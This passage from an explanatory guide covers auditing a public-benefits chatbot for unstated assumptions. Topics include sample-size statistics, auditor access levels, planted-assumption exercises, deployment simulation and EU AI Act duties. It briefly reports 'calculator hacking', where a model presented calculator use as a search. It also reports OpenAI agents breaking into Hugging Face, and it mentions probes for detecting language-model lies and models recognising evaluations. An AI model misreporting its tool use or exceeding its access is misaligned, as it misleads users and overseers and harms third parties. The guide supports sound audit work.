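$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A perfect score therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 5%. If the chatbot answered 2,000 such questions a week, it could give almost 100 people the wrong country's rules. After $n$ tests without a failure, this upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$.

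| Independent tests | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 773 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

Requiring a perfect score would reject many good models. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. If the office runs 773 tests and allows three failures, the chatbot's chance of being accepted rises to about 46%, while the limit stays at 1%.

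These calculations assume independent tests, but an auditor often gets to 60 prompts by writing 12 questions and rewording each one five times. A chatbot that handles one question about maternity payments correctly will probably handle the other four wordings too. If $m$ is the number of wordings per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, $n$ prompts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

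independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 prompts are worth 20 tests, and the plausible failure rate rises to 14%. If all five wordings always give the same result, the prompts are worth only 12 tests, and the limit is 22%. The office can't estimate the correlation from a perfect score, because there are no failures to compare. It should therefore count questions, not wordings.

The limit also applies only to the kind of question the office sampled, so sixty questions in English provide little evidence about users who write in Polish.

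### Adding contrary evidence

The office next checks whether the chatbot stops defaulting to Irish rules when it should. One test user writes that she lives in Newry and has lost her job in Dundalk. Newry is in Northern Ireland, so UK rules may apply to her. Other versions of the prompt name the United Kingdom, or mention Newry several messages before the question.

If the chatbot responds correctly to "United Kingdom" but not to "Newry", it may be ignoring the evidence or may not know where Newry is. Asking it where Newry is would help show which. The office should also include details that shouldn't matter, such as a sister who lives in Newry, because irrelevant text can change a model's default.

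### What each level of access buys

So far the office has needed only the chatbot's answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model. They trained small networks, which they call probes, to carry out three auditing tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

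In one task, Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps. Except with the smallest probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Access mattered far more when the task was to catch a dishonest developer, who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the probe's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, perhaps because it retains information about the input that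 later layers lose.

For the third task, detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit of full access. A probe using that layer and 100 transcripts had an average AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. But these probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on some kinds of lies more access made the results worse.

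A country default shows up in a chatbot's answers, much like the gap between groups, so an office with a small budget should probably pay for more test questions before negotiating for access to activations. This is an extrapolation, since none of the three tasks involved defaults and the classifiers were very simple, with only five inputs each.

If the supplier's model is open, the office can also train a probe to read the country from the activations, then steer or erase that information and see whether the answer changes. This could reveal a dependence on the country that the office's test questions did not trigger, though the office would still have to confirm that ordinary questions can trigger it.

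Outside auditors often have to accept whatever access a developer offers. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### Looking for assumptions that nobody listed

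The chatbot might also answer as if every claimant has a bank account, or as if a claimant's children live with her full-time. The office's table lists neither assumption, and asking more questions about countries would not reveal them.

Two auditors who work separately can roughly estimate how many unwarranted assumptions they both missed. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's assumptions, so her 10 may be about half of the total, which would then be about 20. Together the auditors found 16, so about four would remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both auditors are likely to notice the obvious assumptions and miss the subtle ones.

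The office can also test its auditors on planted assumptions. It could fine-tune copies of the model to assume, for instance, that every claimant rents a home, and give the copies to auditors who don't know what to look for. If the auditors find nine out of ten planted assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 56% to almost 100%. They should also examine some unaltered copies, to show how many problems they report when nothing has been planted.

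Success rates depend heavily on how the researcher plants the assumption, so this exercise is better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural assumptions an audit will miss. If the supplier doesn't allow fine-tuning, the office could use a similar open model. It could also put a false rule in the system prompt, but an assumption planted this way is easier to dislodge than one planted by fine-tuning.

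### Replaying real conversations

Test questions written by auditors show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it will happen in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI has used to estimate this for new models:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
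2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and use it to estimate how often the behaviour will occur.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the estimates.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they made predictions about 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The results for earlier models were retrospective.

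OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its predictions of how often behaviours would occur after release. If a behaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

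The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It gave a better estimate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and its average score on the measure chosen in advance was no better.

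Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, 5.4% of real ones, and almost all traditional tests.

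The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At that rate, an auditor would need about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Outside auditors can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. The Irish office has a better source if privacy rules let it use the questions residents have already sent to its staff, though people may write differently to a chatbot.

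A grader will have trouble judging an answer that depends on facts the user left out. For example, if a real user never said where she lived, nobody can tell from the conversation whether an answer about Irish rules was right for her. The grader can still count how often the chatbot assumed a country without saying so.

### What developers already test

The supplier's own tests may not replace this work. The behaviours in OpenAI's study belong to categories that the company reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. They cover disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as lying about the use of a tool. An honest answer based on the wrong country's benefit rules fits neither class, so the office can learn little about its own risk from a good result on these categories. However, OpenAI says its method could estimate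 any property of a model in use, which would include domain defaults if someone wrote a grader for them.

### Setting the pass mark and testing again

The office should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It might require that the plausible rate of wrong-country answers be below 1%, and that changing a name alter no more answers than repeating the prompt does, give or take two percentage points. It also has to decide in advance whether an answer that compares Ireland with other countries is a failure, because afterwards it may be tempted to choose whichever definition lets the chatbot pass.

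The choice of measure matters too. If Williams and colleagues hadn't committed to one in advance, they could have reported only that their method gave the better estimate for just over half of the behaviours.

If the chatbot fails, the office will probably edit the system prompt and try again. The office then needs new questions, because the edit may correct only the answers that failed. Even with new questions, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A chatbot with a 5% failure rate has a 4.6% chance of passing 60 independent tests without a failure. If the office tries ten versions, all with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The office should confirm any pass on a final set of questions it has never used.

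The office also has to repeat the audit whenever the supplier updates the model or someone changes the system prompt. For example, adding "Give one clear answer" to the prompt could stop the chatbot from asking whether the user lives with a partner. If the office keeps the old questions when it adds new ones, it can see which answers changed.

### What EU law asks

Most of the detailed duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this category, including assessing eligibility for essential public assistance benefits. The Irish chatbot may fall under this use, depending on how the office uses it.

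The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make a similar distinction for recruitment. Software that scores job applicants for an employer is high-risk, but software that suggests CV improvements and shows them only to the applicant is not, because the applicant uses it outside the selection process. By analogy, a chatbot that only advises claimants may not be high-risk, but one that passes its conclusions to caseworkers probably is.

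The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives the example of a system that supplies regulatory references. Under the Commission's draft, a system that profiles people doesn't qualify for this exemption.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems. It requires developers' data practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data measure and represent. For example, developers might assume that everyone whose claim was rejected in the past was ineligible. A false assumption about the data can lead to a built-in assumption in the finished model, but the two are different.

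Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must take account of the geographical setting where the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. This is the closest the article comes to addressing jurisdiction. American questions, for example, would be poor test data for a chatbot serving Irish residents.

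Under the Act's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation must include any use of pretrained systems from third parties, the main design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", dated and signed test reports, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The office's table of requirements and its test records could form part of this documentation, but neither Article 10 nor Annex IV sets a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate. The EU's standards committee is still working on standards that explain how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

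According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes some audits easier. An auditor checking whether real users of different ethnic origins get different answers may need data on ethnic origin, which EU law protects strictly. The original Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

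The 2028 date matters for medical devices, which the original Act included among its regulated products. The Act applies to these products alongside existing product laws. Where a product law already gives equivalent protection, the amendment lets the Commission limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements. A manufacturer may therefore have to check medical-device law for some of its duties.

### Choosing a remedy

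Once the audit finds an unwanted assumption, the office has several ways to respond.

| Remedy | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The missing fact changes the answer | Too many questions may make people give up |
| State the scope | The default is right for nearly everyone | Users may not read the statement or realise that it excludes them |
| Change the system prompt | The office can describe the right default | The instruction may fail on some topics or overcorrect |
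| Retrain the model | The fault persists under many prompts | It needs suitable data and access, and can change other behaviour |
| Edit the internals | The assumption is easy to isolate | Other copies may remain, or useful knowledge may disappear |
| Don't deploy | The likely harm is greater than the benefit | People may use an untested chatbot instead |

Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location or stating the scope of the answer, and advise against inferring the country from language alone. The choice between asking and stating depends on how often the default is wrong. If $q$ is the probability that it is wrong for a given user, $L$ is the loss this causes and $c$ is the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

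$$qL > c$$

Suppose a wrong answer wastes two hours of a user's time and asking a question takes ten seconds. If 40% of users live with a partner and the chatbot assumes that everyone lives alone, the expected loss is 48 minutes per user, so it should ask. If only one user in a thousand lives outside Ireland, assuming Irish rules wastes about seven seconds per user on average, so it is enough to say "This applies to people living in Ireland." The calculation would change if a wrong answer could cost someone months of payments.

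Changing the system prompt takes little work and should usually come before retraining. None of the system prompts that Wang and Suresh tested named a country, so their results don't show how well an instruction to use Irish rules would work. The office has to test this itself, including on topics where American or British rules are much more common in the training data.

Retraining makes more sense if the chatbot still fails after several prompt changes, but the office may need its supplier to do it. Editing the model's internals is harder to justify. Researchers who removed latents linked to race from clinical models found that this did little to reduce bias in realistic tasks, and that a simple instruction often worked better.

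The office can release the chatbot only for the topics it passes on. If the chatbot passes on unemployment and maternity payments but keeps applying British rules to disability payments, the office can send disability questions to its staff until a new version passes.
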